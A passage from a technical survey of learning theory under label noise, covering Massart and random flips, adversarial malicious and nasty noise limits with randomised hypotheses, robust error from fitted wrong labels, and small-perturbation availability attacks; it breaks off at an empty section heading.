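People mislabel difficult cases more often than easy ones. The Massart noise model allows for this by letting the flip rate ρ(x) depend on the input, up to a bound η below 1/2. The theory usually assumes that some rule in the class gives every input its correct label. The lowest possible error on the noisy labels is then the average flip rate, E[ρ(x)].

Massart noise requires no more data than random flips at the constant rate η. Diochnos proves this for a stronger opponent, who gets a chance to flip each label with probability η and may decline it. If the opponent takes every chance, the result is random noise. Each time the opponent declines a chance, the perfect rule makes one fewer mistake, and no other hypothesis can gain more than that. The perfect rule's lead over a bad hypothesis is therefore never smaller than under random noise. An opponent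 who takes each chance at x with probability ρ(x)/η produces Massart noise, so 4,952 examples are still enough in the case with η = 20%.

The difficulty is computational, because finding the linear classifier (or "halfspace") with the fewest training errors is NP-hard when labels are noisy. According to *Learning General Halfspaces with General Massart Noise under the Gaussian Distribution* (2021), algorithms from 2019 and 2020 avoid this search and reach an error of η + ε on the noisy labels for any distribution of inputs, in time polynomial in the dimension and 1/ε.

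If every flip rate equals η, this guarantee is within ε of the optimum. If the flip rate is instead 30% on 1% of the inputs and zero on the rest, the lowest noisy error is 0.3%, but the guarantee still allows 30%. Since almost all labels are correct, the clean error could also be about 30%. The guarantee is no better than under uniform 30% noise because the algorithm doesn't know which inputs have noisy labels.

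Lower bounds suggest that no practical algorithm can do much better on every distribution. They apply to statistical-query algorithms, which use estimates of averages over the data, each with limited accuracy, instead of individual examples. *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2020) showed that no efficient statistical-query algorithm achieves an error below a constant times η, even when the lowest achievable error on the noisy labels is close to zero. *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Nasser and Tiegel, 2022) raised this limit to η itself, even when the overwhelming majority of examples have no noise. This limit matches the error of the known algorithms, which can also run on statistical queries.

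These bounds do not rule out every efficient algorithm. Parity functions, which depend on whether the number of ones among certain input bits is odd, can be learned efficiently from clean examples but not from statistical queries. However, the known methods fail under random label noise, and Diochnos notes that researchers widely believe the noisy problem is hard.

Assumptions about the inputs can make learning much easier. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) summarizes what is known for normally distributed inputs and a constant η below 1/2. If the boundary passes through the origin, a learner can come within ε of the lowest noisy error in polynomial time. For other boundaries the time is quasi-polynomial, d^Θ(log(1/ε)) in d dimensions, so the exponent grows as ε shrinks.

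A weaker condition, Tsybakov noise, lets flip rates come arbitrarily close to 1/2 but limits how many inputs have such rates. Nasser and Tiegel show that, for many settings of this condition, efficient statistical-query algorithms cannot guarantee even an error below 50% when the inputs can have any distribution.

### When the noise reverses the signal

If the flip rate exceeds 1/2 at some inputs, more data can lead the learner to the wrong answer. Suppose the correct labels are certain, the flip rate is 60% on a tenth of the inputs, and all other labels are intact, so 6% of all labels are wrong. Measured against these noisy labels, the correct rule has an error of 6%, while a rule that gives the wrong label on that tenth has an error of 4%. A learner that minimises the noisy error therefore chooses the second rule, which has an error of 10% against the correct labels. Flipping 20% of all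 labels at random would have caused no lasting error.

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise: Ignorance Is Bliss*, measure this effect with the relative signal strength. With two classes, it is

(noisy p(x) − ½) / (clean p(x) − ½),

or zero if this ratio is negative. It is infinite where the clean p(x) is exactly 1/2, since any prediction is equally good there. Random flips give a strength of 1 − 2ρ everywhere else. With K classes, compare the most likely class with each other class j in turn, divide the noisy gap in probability by the clean gap, and take the smallest ratio. For example, if the clean probabilities are (0, 1, 0) and the noisy ones are (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), the ratios are 0.3 and 0.5, so the strength is 0.3. If the noise makes a wrong class the most likely one, the strength is zero.

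This leads to a generalisation of the formula for random flips. For every classifier and every κ > 0,

clean excess error ≤ P(strength is at most κ) + noisy excess error / κ.

At inputs where the strength exceeds κ, the clean excess is at most 1/κ times the noisy excess. At all other inputs, the clean excess is at most 1.

Let ε now be the largest share of inputs on which the strength may be at most κ. Zhu and colleagues prove that for every learning method there is a problem within these limits on which its expected clean excess error is at least

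(1 − 1/K)ε + a constant × 1/(κ√n).

The second term vanishes as n grows, but the first does not. To see why, suppose a single input has probability ε and its noisy label is always 1. Its correct label could be any of the K classes, and the noisy data would be the same in each case. Any prediction is therefore right in only one of K equally possible cases, so in at least one case this input adds at least (1 − 1/K)ε to the learner's expected error. With two classes and ε = 10%, this is 5%.

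The share ε can also include inputs where the signal is weak but still points to the right class, which a learner can eventually predict correctly. A second theorem by Zhu and colleagues assumes that very weak signals are rare. The only permanent term in its upper bound is then the share of inputs on which noise reverses or erases the signal.

The same work shows that ignoring the noise is nearly optimal in this worst-case sense. Empirical risk minimisation on the noisy labels has an expected clean excess of at most ε plus a term of order √(V/n)/κ, up to logarithms, provided the hypothesis class contains the Bayes classifier for the noisy labels. V is the Natarajan dimension of the hypothesis class, which extends the VC dimension to several classes. The terms that do not shrink as n grows are ε in this upper bound and (1 − 1/K)ε in the lower bound, which differ by a factor of two when there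 are two classes. A learner that knew where the signal was unreliable could close this gap by guessing at random there.

A learner that knows more about the noise can do better than one that ignores it. In the Gaussian example with class means at ±2σ, if 40% of the label-1 examples are mislabelled as 0 and all label-0 examples are labelled correctly, the noisy probability of label 1 is 0.6p(x), which exceeds 1/2 only where p(x) is above 0.83. Ignoring the noise therefore moves the threshold from 0 to 0.40σ and raises the clean error from 2.3% to 3.2%. A learner that knows the two flip rates can recover the Bayes classifier by predicting 1 wherever the noisy probability exceeds 0.3.

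Label noise does not change the Bayes classifier if the most likely class stays the same at every input. When each input has only one possible correct label, this only requires that label to remain more common than any single wrong one. With ten classes and evenly spread errors, almost 90% of the labels can therefore be wrong. A guarantee for every clean distribution requires the errors to be equally likely to produce each wrong class. In simulations by Zhu and colleagues, classifiers stayed close to the Bayes error until the share of wrong labels reached about 50% for two Gaussian classes and 90% for MNIST digits, where their performance dropped sharply. Heavy noise still slows learning. At 80% wrong labels and ten classes, the relative signal strength is 0.11, so each percentage point of excess error on noisy labels corresponds to up to nine points on clean labels.

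Large networks trained directly on noisy labels do not behave this well, because they also fit the wrong labels. Zhu and colleagues therefore took features from DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, and fitted only a linear classifier to the noisy labels. They tested it on CIFAR-N, the CIFAR images with labels from human annotators. Its "worst" label set uses a wrong label for every image that at least one annotator mislabelled.

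| Training labels | Share wrong | Test error, noise ignored | Test error, best specialised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, majority vote | about 9% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| CIFAR-10, worst | 40% | 4.3% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | about 40% | 16.8% | 26.2% |

The low errors are due largely to the features, which the specialised methods did not use. The small effect of the noise is better evidence for the theory, since raising the share of wrong labels from 9% to 40% added only 3 points of test error on CIFAR-10. Zhu and colleagues estimated that the worst labels reverse or erase the signal on at most 4% of the images, although this estimate relies on fitted classifiers. The test error of 1.3% is below the soft-label estimates of 3% to 5% for the Bayes error. Unless DINOv2 had learned from the test images, those estimates must be too high for CIFAR-10's official labels.

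### Random flips and the robust error

Random flips leave the Bayes classifier unchanged, but they can change the robust Bayes classifier. Let B again be the probability that some point within r of an input gets a different prediction from the input itself. At such inputs the adversary can cause an error whatever the label, so flips have no effect on the count. At all others they act as before. Adding the two parts gives

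noisy robust error = ρ + (1 − 2ρ) × clean robust error + ρB.

The last term penalises classifiers with boundaries near the data. In the Gaussian example at r = 1.5σ, the threshold at 0 has a clean robust error of 30.9%, against 50% for a constant classifier. With 30% of labels flipped, the threshold's noisy robust error is 51.6%, while the constant classifier's stays at 50%. Minimising robust error on these labels would therefore select the constant classifier over the threshold, even with unlimited data.

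Large neural networks can fit every noisy label exactly and still have a low ordinary error, a phenomenon called benign overfitting. However, fitting the noise can make the robust error high. Suppose inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, the correct label is always 0, and random noise flips 5% of 1,000 training labels. A classifier can predict 1 at exactly the 50 or so mislabelled points and 0 everywhere else. Its ordinary error is zero, because single points have no probability. At r = 0.01, however, each mislabelled point makes about 2% of the inputs vulnerable, so the robust error is about 63%. With 10,000 training examples, the robust error exceeds 99.9%.

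Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, prove a general version for two classes with certain correct labels. Choose any bounded, closed region C that contains a share q of the inputs, and let M be the number of balls of radius r/2 needed to cover it. If

n ≥ (8M/(qρ)) × ln(2M/δ),

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all the noisy labels has a robust error of at least q/4. The proof has four steps:

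1. One of the classes makes up at least half of the probability in C. Consider only this class.
2. Discard every ball that contains less than 1/(2M) of the class's probability in C. The discarded balls together hold at most half of it.
3. With this many examples, each remaining ball almost certainly contains a mislabelled training example of the class.
4. Two points in the same ball are at most r apart, so the adversary can move every input in the ball to the mislabelled example, where the classifier predicts the wrong label.

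The theorem applies to any type of classifier, but the sample it requires can be enormous. In the one-dimensional example, it guarantees a robust error of 25% from about 133,000 examples. For a 784-dimensional cube, the size of an MNIST image, it needs more than 10⁵⁰⁰ examples when the adversary can change every value by 0.2. If a tenth of the inputs lie in a cluster that one ball covers, a sample of order 1/ρ is enough, but the guaranteed robust error is only 2.5%.

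The required sample cannot be much smaller in general. Paleka and Sanyal consider inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, with r below a quarter of the sphere's radius. A classifier can fit 1.01^d noisy examples while its robust error tends to zero as d grows. For d = 3,072, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 2 × 10¹³ examples. The error can stay small because random points on the sphere are so far apart that the balls around the mislabelled ones contain almost no other inputs.

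Real networks become vulnerable with only tens of thousands of noisy examples, so how they fit wrong labels must matter. Paleka and Sanyal give an example in which the inputs lie on a line in the plane. To fit a mislabelled point, the classifier predicts the wrong label on a T-shaped region. The narrow stem touches the line only at that point, but the wide top lies just off the line, where the adversary can reach it from many correctly classified inputs. On the order of 1/ρ examples are then enough to produce a large robust error. They conjecture that networks with one hidden layer behave similarly.

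A learner that leaves wrong labels unfitted avoids this problem. Paleka and Sanyal cite experiments in which adversarial training did not memorise them.

### Random flips compared with chosen and human errors

An adversary who chooses where to put the wrong labels can do more damage than chance, but Paleka and Sanyal bound the difference for classifiers that fit every label. Their poisoner adds mislabelled points anywhere in the support of the distribution, up to a fraction η of a training set of size m. Suppose these points make a share R of the inputs vulnerable at radius r. Random flips at the same rate then make at least R/2 vulnerable at radius 2r, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the random sample has at least

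(2m/R) × ln(ηm/δ)

examples. The proof again discards balls with little probability, this time those around the poisoner's points. Random sampling puts a mislabelled example in each remaining ball, and from there radius 2r covers the whole ball.

These allowances are large. If 100 poisoned points in a set of 10,000 make half of the inputs vulnerable, the theorem guarantees that random flips make a quarter vulnerable only when the set has about 304,000 examples, about 3,000 of them mislabelled. Doubling the radius also multiplies a ball's volume by 2^d. The theorem counts only vulnerability near mislabelled points, not near the true boundary between classes. It shows that random flips and poisoning are comparable up to these factors, but not that they do equal harm at the same radius and sample size.

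Human labelling errors can harm robustness less than random flips do, because they tend to fall on unusual inputs. Suppose half of all inputs come from a few common groups and the other half from a great many rare ones. If all the wrong labels are in rare groups, each makes only a tiny share of inputs vulnerable to attack, and a classifier can fit them while staying robust. If the same number of errors is spread over all the data, some fall in the common groups, where they make many inputs vulnerable.

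Paleka and Sanyal tested this by training ResNet34 networks until they fitted every label of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They used the human majority-vote labels, the original labels, and random flips at the same rate as the human errors. Under projected gradient descent attacks, random flips led to higher robust error than human errors did on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on human labels was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels. The CIFAR-10 images that people mislabelled also had higher memorisation scores, meaning that a network's loss on such an image rises more when the image is missing from its training data. This fits the explanation that people make most of their mistakes on atypical images.

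## Training examples chosen by an adversary: the lowest error still possible

An adversary can put every corrupted example where it does the most harm, whereas random errors and careless annotators' mistakes are not coordinated. At a corruption rate of η, the lowest error that a learner can guarantee, however large its sample, ranges from about η/2 to 2η. The exact value depends on who picks the corrupted examples, what the adversary may change in them, and whether the learner may return a randomised hypothesis.

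The standard results assume that the test examples are clean and that one rule in the hypothesis class, called the target, labels every clean example correctly, so the Bayes error is zero.

### Who chooses what, and when

| Model | Who picks the examples | What the adversary may change | What the adversary has seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise | Chance | Input and label | The examples drawn so far |
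| Nasty noise | The adversary | Input and label | The whole clean sample |
| Nasty classification noise | The adversary | Label only | The whole clean sample |
| Agnostic noise | The adversary | Label only | No sample, only the distribution and the target |

Leslie Valiant proposed the malicious noise model in 1985, a year after he defined PAC learning. The adversary gains control of each training example independently with probability η and may then replace it with any input and label. As Servedio points out, the resulting examples need not be independent, because a replacement can depend on earlier examples.

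Nader Bshouty, Nadav Eiron and Eyal Kushilevitz introduced nasty noise in 2002. In this model, the adversary chooses about ηn of the n clean examples to replace, so it can delete the most informative ones. Under malicious noise, clean examples disappear at random, so the rest are still a random sample from the true distribution.

In the two remaining models, the adversary can only flip labels. Under agnostic noise, it fixes a flipping rule in advance, which may flip most or all of the labels at some inputs as long as the average flip rate is at most η. Under nasty classification noise, it chooses which labels to flip after seeing the sample. The lowest achievable error is the same in both models, and both count as adversarial label flipping here.

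### Two worlds with the same data

Lower bounds for these models use an indistinguishability argument, which Diochnos calls the method of induced distributions. The adversary makes the training data look the same under two different targets, so the learner cannot tell them apart however large the sample is.

For malicious noise, suppose two rules disagree at an input x*, which has probability η/(1 − η), and agree on the inputs that have the remaining probability. At η = 10%, x* has probability 11.1%.

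1. Clean examples make up 90% of the data, and 11.1% of them land at x*. Clean examples at x* are therefore 10% of the data, all with the correct label.
2. Whenever the adversary controls an example, it inserts x* with the wrong label. These insertions are another 10% of the data.
3. The learner sees x* equally often with each label. It would see exactly the same if the other rule were the target.

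A fixed hypothesis always gives the same answer at x*, so in one of the two worlds it is wrong there and has an error of η/(1 − η) = 11.1%. A randomised hypothesis can toss a fresh coin whenever x* appears, which gives an error of η/(2(1 − η)) = 5.6% in each world. No hypothesis does better in both worlds, because the two errors always add up to 11.1%.

The hypothesis itself must toss the coin when it makes predictions. If the learner instead tosses it once during training and returns a fixed hypothesis, the average error is still 5.6%, but half of the time the error is 11.1%, so the learner cannot guarantee less than 11.1% with high probability.

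The same argument limits how much corruption a learner can tolerate if it must reach a given error. Michael Kearns and Ming Li showed that a learner cannot get its error below ε when the malicious noise rate is ε/(1 + ε) or higher, which is 4.8% for ε = 5%. The limit rises to 2ε/(1 + 2ε), or 9.1%, if the learner can output a randomised hypothesis instead of a fixed one. By comparison, a learner can tolerate random label flips at any rate below 50%.

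Nasty noise allows x* to have probability 2η, because the adversary can change examples that already lie there. It flips the label of each example at x* with probability 1/2, so it alters each example in the sample with probability η overall, which is within its budget. The labels at x* are then evenly split in both worlds. A fixed hypothesis has an error of 2η in one of them, while predicting the label at x* by coin toss gives an error of η in both. Since the adversary changes only labels, both bounds also apply to adversarial label flipping.

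Empirical risk minimisation reaches the limit for fixed hypotheses in each model. The target contradicts only corrupted examples, and there are at most about ηn of these, so the hypothesis with the fewest training errors also contradicts at most that many.

- Under malicious noise, even if all of those errors fall on the (1 − η)n clean examples, the error rate there is at most η/(1 − η). The clean examples are a random sample, so with enough data the true error is about the same.
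- Under nasty noise the surviving clean examples are not a random sample, but the original n examples are. The hypothesis makes at most ηn errors on the corrupted sample, which differs from the original in at most ηn places. It therefore makes at most 2ηn errors on the original, and its true error is at most about 2η.

### Reaching the malicious limit with a randomised hypothesis

The coin toss is easy to find on a single heavy input, but it is harder to find one randomised hypothesis that is good enough for every possible target in an arbitrary class. In 1999, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues came close to an error of η/(2(1 − η)), but they needed a sample larger than the set of all possible inputs. With a sample proportional to the VC dimension d, they could only get the error down to 6/7 of the fixed limit, which is 9.5% at η = 10%. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026),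 a preprint from April, closes this gap by showing that a sample of order d/ε² is enough to reach an error of η/(2(1 − η)) + ε.

The learner does not know which examples are corrupted, so it looks for a hypothesis h that satisfies one condition for every rule c in the class:

expected mistakes of h on the examples that c gets right ≤ ½ × number of examples that c gets wrong.

When c is the target, it gets at most ηn examples wrong, so h makes at most ηn/2 mistakes on the clean ones in expectation. Dividing by the (1 − η)n clean examples gives an expected error rate of at most η/(2(1 − η)) on them.

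Blanc writes the condition as a linear loss. Let the labels be +1 and −1, and let m(x) be the average prediction of h at x, between −1 and 1. The loss of h against c is the sample average of

c(x)y·(2 − m(x)y) − m(x)y.

An example that c gets right contributes four times the probability that h errs on it, and an example that c gets wrong contributes −2. The condition therefore holds exactly when this loss is at most zero. For a given c, the loss is linear in m, so the loss of a mixture of hypotheses is the average of their losses.

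This linearity lets Blanc apply von Neumann's minimax theorem to a game in which the learner picks h and an opponent picks c. If the learner can keep the average loss at or below zero whenever it knows the opponent's probability of picking each c, then a single h keeps the loss at or below zero against every c, up to an arbitrarily small error for infinite classes. The learner can solve the easier problem, with known probabilities, one input at a time.

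Suppose that rules carrying a share v of the opponent's probability predict 1 at x, and let g be the probability that h predicts 1 there. The condition must hold whichever label the training example has:

- if the label is 1, then (1 − g)·v ≤ ½(1 − v),
- if the label is 0, then g·(1 − v) ≤ ½v.

At v = 50%, these constraints force g to be exactly 50%. At v = 60%, g must lie between 66.7% and 75%, so copying the vote (g = 60%) is too low and always following the majority (g = 100%) is too high.

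A majority vote among a few randomly drawn rules falls in between. If the learner draws seven rules with the opponent's probabilities and takes their majority, it predicts 1 with probability 71% when v = 60%. Near an even split, g must change exactly twice as fast as v, but it changes 1.9 times as fast with a majority of five rules and 2.2 times as fast with a majority of seven. Blanc therefore uses the seven-rule majority with probability 16/19 and a single random rule otherwise. With this mixture, g changes exactly twice as fast as v near an even split, and both inequalities hold for every v.

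Small committees also reduce the number of training examples needed. The class of seven-rule majorities has a VC dimension of order d, so a hypothesis built from them that does well on the sample also does well on new data. If the hypothesis could use any g at each input, it could satisfy the condition on the training examples and still be useless on other inputs.

To find the mixture, the learner starts with any rule from the class. In each round it finds the rule c that most violates the condition and adds it to the mixture with a weight that shrinks from round to round. It stops when no violation exceeds ε. Each search is a weighted version of empirical risk minimisation, and Blanc proves that the number of rounds is of order 1/ε.

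The majority votes produce a hypothesis outside the class, which is necessary. Suppose there are ten inputs, and each rule in the class predicts 1 at exactly one of them. The adversary makes the data look uniform over the ten inputs with every label 0. At η = 10% it can do this for any target, by giving the input where the target predicts 1 probability zero and inserting that input with label 0. Every mixture of rules from the class predicts 1 somewhere, and its error is at least 10% for at least one target. A majority vote of seven different rules predicts 0 everywhere and makes no errors on this data.

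### Nasty noise and label flipping

The same learner has an error of at most about 3η/2 under nasty noise. In expectation, it makes at most ηn/2 mistakes on the examples the adversary left alone. It never sees the ηn clean examples the adversary removed, and it may get all of them wrong. The expected total is therefore at most 3ηn/2 mistakes on the original sample.

Before Blanc's paper, the best lower bound for randomised hypotheses was η, which came from the coin toss at x*. Blanc raises it to 3η/2 by having the adversary hide a second important input. Suppose η = 10% and the class can label about 1,000 inputs in every possible way.

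1. In the true distribution, input A has probability 10%, input B has probability 10%, and the other inputs share the remaining 80%, at about 0.08% each.
2. The adversary removes the clean examples at B. It turns a few of them into examples of B with the wrong label, just enough for B to appear as often as an ordinary input. It turns the rest into examples of A with the wrong label.
3. The learner sees A with evenly split labels, so it is wrong there half of the time, which costs 5%.
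4. B looks like any other input with a consistent label. The learner's best policy is to trust all such labels, because nearly all of them are correct, and so it gets B wrong. That costs another 10%.

The total is 15%, or 3η/2. For a class of VC dimension d, the bound is lower by an amount of order 1/d, so the full 3η/2 applies only when d is large.

A learner that knows the input distribution would notice that B should make up 10% of the data and is almost absent. It could then toss a coin at B as well as at A, for an error of 5% + 5% = 10%. Blanc proves that an error of η + ε is always achievable in this setting. For each rule c, the learner estimates how many corruptions the adversary would have needed if c were the target. It considers many regions F of inputs and takes the largest value of

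(share of the sample that contradicts c or lies in F) − (true probability of F).

For the target, this is close to zero on clean data, and each corrupted example can raise it by at most 1/n, so it ends up at η or slightly above. The learner returns a hypothesis that differs from every rule c with at most the probability estimated for c. A minimax argument again shows that such a hypothesis exists. The learner can use a trustworthy sample of unlabelled inputs, of order d/ε⁴ up to logarithmic factors, instead of a full description of the input distribution. Nobody has yet found an efficient version of this method, even for classes in which empirical risk minimisation is easy.

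For label flipping, the condition is simpler. The hypothesis h must disagree with each rule c no more often than the training labels do, up to ε. The target disagrees with at most a fraction η of the labels, so the error of h is at most about η. Such an h exists because, if the opponent's probabilities are known, the majority vote of the rules at each input disagrees with them as little as any label could. Blanc shows that this condition is equivalent to multiaccuracy, a requirement from algorithmic fairness research that prevents predictions from being biased for or against any group on a list.

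| Corruption | Limit, fixed hypothesis | Limit, randomised hypothesis | Values at η = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise | η/(1 − η) | η/(2(1 − η)) | 11.1% and 5.6% |
| Nasty noise, unknown input distribution | 2η | 3η/2 | 20% and 15% |
| Nasty noise, known input distribution | 2η | η | 20% and 10% |
| Adversarial label flipping | 2η | η | 20% and 10% |

All of these are worst cases over the targets and input distributions that the model allows, and a learner with finite data needs an additional error allowance of ε.

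Empirical risk minimisation is optimal among fixed hypotheses in every row, but no single method is optimal among randomised hypotheses in every row. Suppose that 20% of the training examples are at x* with label 1, 10% are at x* with label 0, and the other 70% are uncontroversial. If the correct label is 1, malicious noise at 10% could have produced these data, and achieving the malicious limit requires predicting 1 at x* at least 75% of the time. If the correct label is 0, label flipping at 20% could have produced them, and achieving the label-flipping limit requires predicting 1 at most 66.7% of the time. No method can do both, so the best choice depends on which kind of corruption is expected. If that is unknown, the seven-rule method is a reasonable compromise, since its error under label flipping is at most about 3η/2, below the 2η of empirical risk minimisation.

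### The objection to a single heavy input

The lower bounds for fixed hypotheses use two targets that disagree only on one frequent input. Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because someone who sees the same input in a tenth of all cases could look up its label. Most real inputs, such as photographs, hardly ever repeat.

A fixed hypothesis can also limit the worst-case error when the disagreement between targets is spread over many inputs. Let x be uniform between −1 and 1, and suppose the target is a threshold at either 0 or 0.4. The two targets differ on 20% of inputs. An adversary with a budget of 10% flips each label between 0 and 0.4 with probability 1/2, so both targets produce the same data. A threshold at 0.2 errs on 10% of inputs whichever target is correct, which matches the expected error of a coin toss. Empirical risk minimisation does not favour this threshold, because every threshold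 from 0 to 0.4 has the same expected training error. A learner that picks either end risks an error of 20%.

Blanc's general method turns a randomised hypothesis into a fixed one by drawing a prediction once for each possible input and keeping it. The total error is then a sum of many small, nearly independent contributions, so it stays close to its average. If no input has a probability above 0.01% and the draws are fully independent, the error increases by at most 1.2 percentage points with 95% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality. The increase disappears when inputs are continuous. The limits of 2η and η/(1 − η) therefore apply to fixed hypotheses only when some inputs have substantial probability.

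A hypothesis made this way would be a poor choice against an adversary who also perturbs test inputs. Wherever the original hypothesis was undecided, the fixed one's predictions vary haphazardly between neighbouring inputs, so a tiny perturbation can change them.

### Clean labels and corrupted labels

When an adversary flips a fraction η of the labels, the target itself has an error of η on the corrupted labels, so empirical risk minimisation reaches an error of about η on them. This is consistent with the limit of 2η, which applies to error against the clean target.

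In the two-world example with η = 10%, x* has probability 20% and half of its labels are wrong. The three possible strategies have these errors:

| Prediction at x* | Error on corrupted labels | Error on clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| The target's label | 10% | 0% |
| The opposite label | 10% | 20% |
| A coin toss | 10% | 10% |

Randomising reduces the error only when the error is measured on clean labels rather than corrupted ones. Clean labels are usually the ones that matter if the corruption affects only the training data.

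### When the clean Bayes error is not zero

Blanc's theorems assume a perfect target, but the counting arguments extend to classes without one. Let L be the clean error of the best rule in the class. With enough data, the same reasoning gives the following guarantees:

| Corruption | Empirical risk minimisation | Blanc's randomised hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise | L + η/(1 − η) | 1.5L + η/(2(1 − η)) |
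| Adversarial label flipping | L + 2η | 2L + η |

L has a larger coefficient in the last column because Blanc's conditions keep h close to the best rule rather than to the clean labels, so the best rule's own mistakes count again. In the example with Gaussian class means at ±2σ, the best threshold has an error of 2.3%. At η = 10%, randomising lowers the guaranteed bound on the error from 13.4% to 9.0% under malicious noise, and from 22.3% to 14.6% under label flipping. This advantage disappears when L reaches η/(1 − η) under malicious noise or η under label flipping.

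The adversary's power does not shrink when the clean labels are noisy. Suppose that label 1 has probability 75% at x* in one world and 25% in the other. The adversary needs to flip only a quarter of the labels at x* to make them even, so with η = 10%, x* can have probability 40%. A wrong fixed answer there adds half of that 40%, or 20 percentage points, to the Bayes error. This excess is again 2η. A coin toss adds 10 points. The upper bounds for empirical risk minimisation under label flipping match the excess of 2η. Blanc's theorems do not address whether a randomised hypothesis can always come within η of the best rule, without the extra L.

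### What efficient algorithms can reach

All these limits assume unlimited computing time. Under that assumption, every class of finite VC dimension is learnable to an error of order η under both malicious and nasty noise. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, ask whether the two noise models remain comparable for algorithms that run in polynomial time.

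They do if the algorithm must work for every input distribution. Any efficient learner that reaches an error of ε under malicious noise yields an efficient learner that reaches about

ε(1 − η) + η

under nasty noise at the same rate. Replacing an example amounts to removing one and adding another. Malicious noise already covers the additions. Removing examples changes the input distribution, and a learner that works for every distribution copes with the new one. It may still be wrong on everything the adversary removed, which accounts for the added η. Inserting the malicious limits for ε gives 2η for fixed hypotheses and 3η/2 for randomised ones, so the conversion loses almost nothing.

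Kearns and Li gave a method that makes ordinary learning algorithms tolerate some malicious noise. If an algorithm needs 1,000 clean examples and the noise rate is 0.7%, about one in 1,000 batches of that size is entirely clean. Running the algorithm on thousands of batches therefore produces at least one good hypothesis, which fresh examples can identify. The conversion implies that efficient learners can also tolerate nasty noise at rates of the same order. However, repeating the training and comparing the results on held-out data can fail under nasty noise, because the adversary sees all the batches and the held-out data before deciding what to corrupt. Blanc and colleagues therefore had to find another way to make such a learner succeed with high probability.

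The equivalence breaks down when the learner has to succeed only on one known distribution. Assume that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, as most of cryptography requires. Then for any factor r, however large, there is a class and a rate η such that, with uniformly distributed inputs,

- an efficient algorithm learns the class to high accuracy under malicious noise at rate η, but
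- no efficient algorithm reaches even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at rate η/r.

The construction hides a secret key in the labels of some inputs, and the labels of the remaining inputs look random to anyone without the key. An error-correcting code stores the key in a string with very few ones. A malicious adversary can only add contradictory examples, so a corrupted bit appears with both labels and the learner can treat it as missing. The code can recover the key even if many bits are missing. A nasty adversary can change the few ones to zeros, which leaves a string of zeros that contains no information about the key.

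This class is artificial, and Blanc and colleagues show that many natural algorithms cannot have such a gap. Suppose an algorithm's output never changes when the same input is added once with each label. If the algorithm tolerates malicious noise at rate η, then it also tolerates nasty noise at any rate below η/2, even on a single distribution. This is because a malicious adversary can imitate each nasty replacement with two insertions, one to cancel the clean example and one to add the new one. The factor of two is unavoidable if one-way functions exist.

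For halfspaces, the lowest error possible in principle is far below what efficient algorithms can guarantee. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2017), in *Learning Geometric Concepts with Nasty Noise*, report that the only known efficient algorithm for arbitrary input distributions had an error proportional to ηd in d dimensions. To explain the lack of progress, they cite Amit Daniely's result that, under plausible complexity assumptions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an error noticeably below 50% in high dimensions, even if η is a tiny constant. With unlimited computation, a learner could guarantee an error of about 1% under malicious noise at η = 1%.

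Assumptions about the inputs again make the problem tractable. For normally distributed inputs, Diakonikolas and colleagues gave a polynomial-time algorithm that learns any halfspace under nasty noise with an error of order η. It estimates how strongly the label correlates with each coordinate, and these correlations nearly determine the halfspace. A small group of corrupted examples can distort the estimates badly only if the examples are extreme in some direction, so the algorithm looks for directions with unusually large variation and removes the outliers there. The error matches the theoretical limit up to a constant factor, but that factor matters in practice. At η = 5%, an error of 10η would be 50%, no better than random guessing.

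Shen (2021), in *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise*, considers halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin, under any isotropic log-concave distribution. He analyses an algorithm by Pranjal Awasthi, Maria-Florina Balcan and Philip Long that reaches a target error of ε whenever the malicious noise rate is below a constant times ε. The algorithm works in phases. In each phase it

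1. keeps only the inputs in a band around its current boundary, and halves the width of the band from one phase to the next,
2. gives less weight to inputs that would make the variation within the band too large,
3. adjusts the boundary by minimising the hinge loss on the reweighted examples.

The number of examples required by the original analysis grew as d³, and later work reduced this to d². Shen shows that about d/ε examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors, which is close to what learning from clean data requires. The algorithm also tolerates nasty noise at rates of order ε if the learner can request a new batch of data in each phase, so that the adversary must corrupt each batch before seeing later ones.

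## Perturbed training inputs with correct labels

An adversary may be able to alter every training example, but only slightly, rather than change a fraction η of them without limit. It moves each input by at most r and leaves all labels correct, aiming to give the trained classifier a high ordinary error on clean test data. Filtering out bad examples is no defence, because every input may have moved and an expert who checked the labels would find no mistakes. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) lists several names for this attack, including delusive attacks, availability attacks and unlearnable examples. The last name refers to a protective use, in which people perturb their photographs before publishing them so that nobody can train a good classifier on them without permission.

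Even a small r can make ordinary training fail. In the Gaussian example with class means at ±2σ, let r = σ/2, and suppose the adversary moves each label-1 input to the nearest even multiple of r and each label-0 input to the nearest odd multiple. No input moves by more than r, but its new position determines its label, so the perturbed data have a Bayes error of zero. A classifier achieves this by predicting 1 where the nearest multiple of r is even and 0 where it is odd. On clean data, about half of each class lies nearest an even multiple, so this classifier's error is 50%, compared with a Bayes error of 2.3%.

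### Moving every point by at most r

*Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) describes the attack with the ∞-Wasserstein distance. A pairing matches clean examples with perturbed examples of the same label, so that the first members of the pairs follow the clean distribution and the second members follow the perturbed one. The distance is the smallest r for which some pairing keeps partners within r of each other with probability one. The ∞-Wasserstein ball of radius r around the clean distribution therefore contains exactly the distributions that an adversary can create by moving each input by at most r.

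The more common Wasserstein distance of order 1 limits only the average movement. An adversary who moved 1% of the inputs by 100r and left the rest alone would stay within an average limit of r but would be far outside the ∞-Wasserstein ball.

### What adversarial training guarantees

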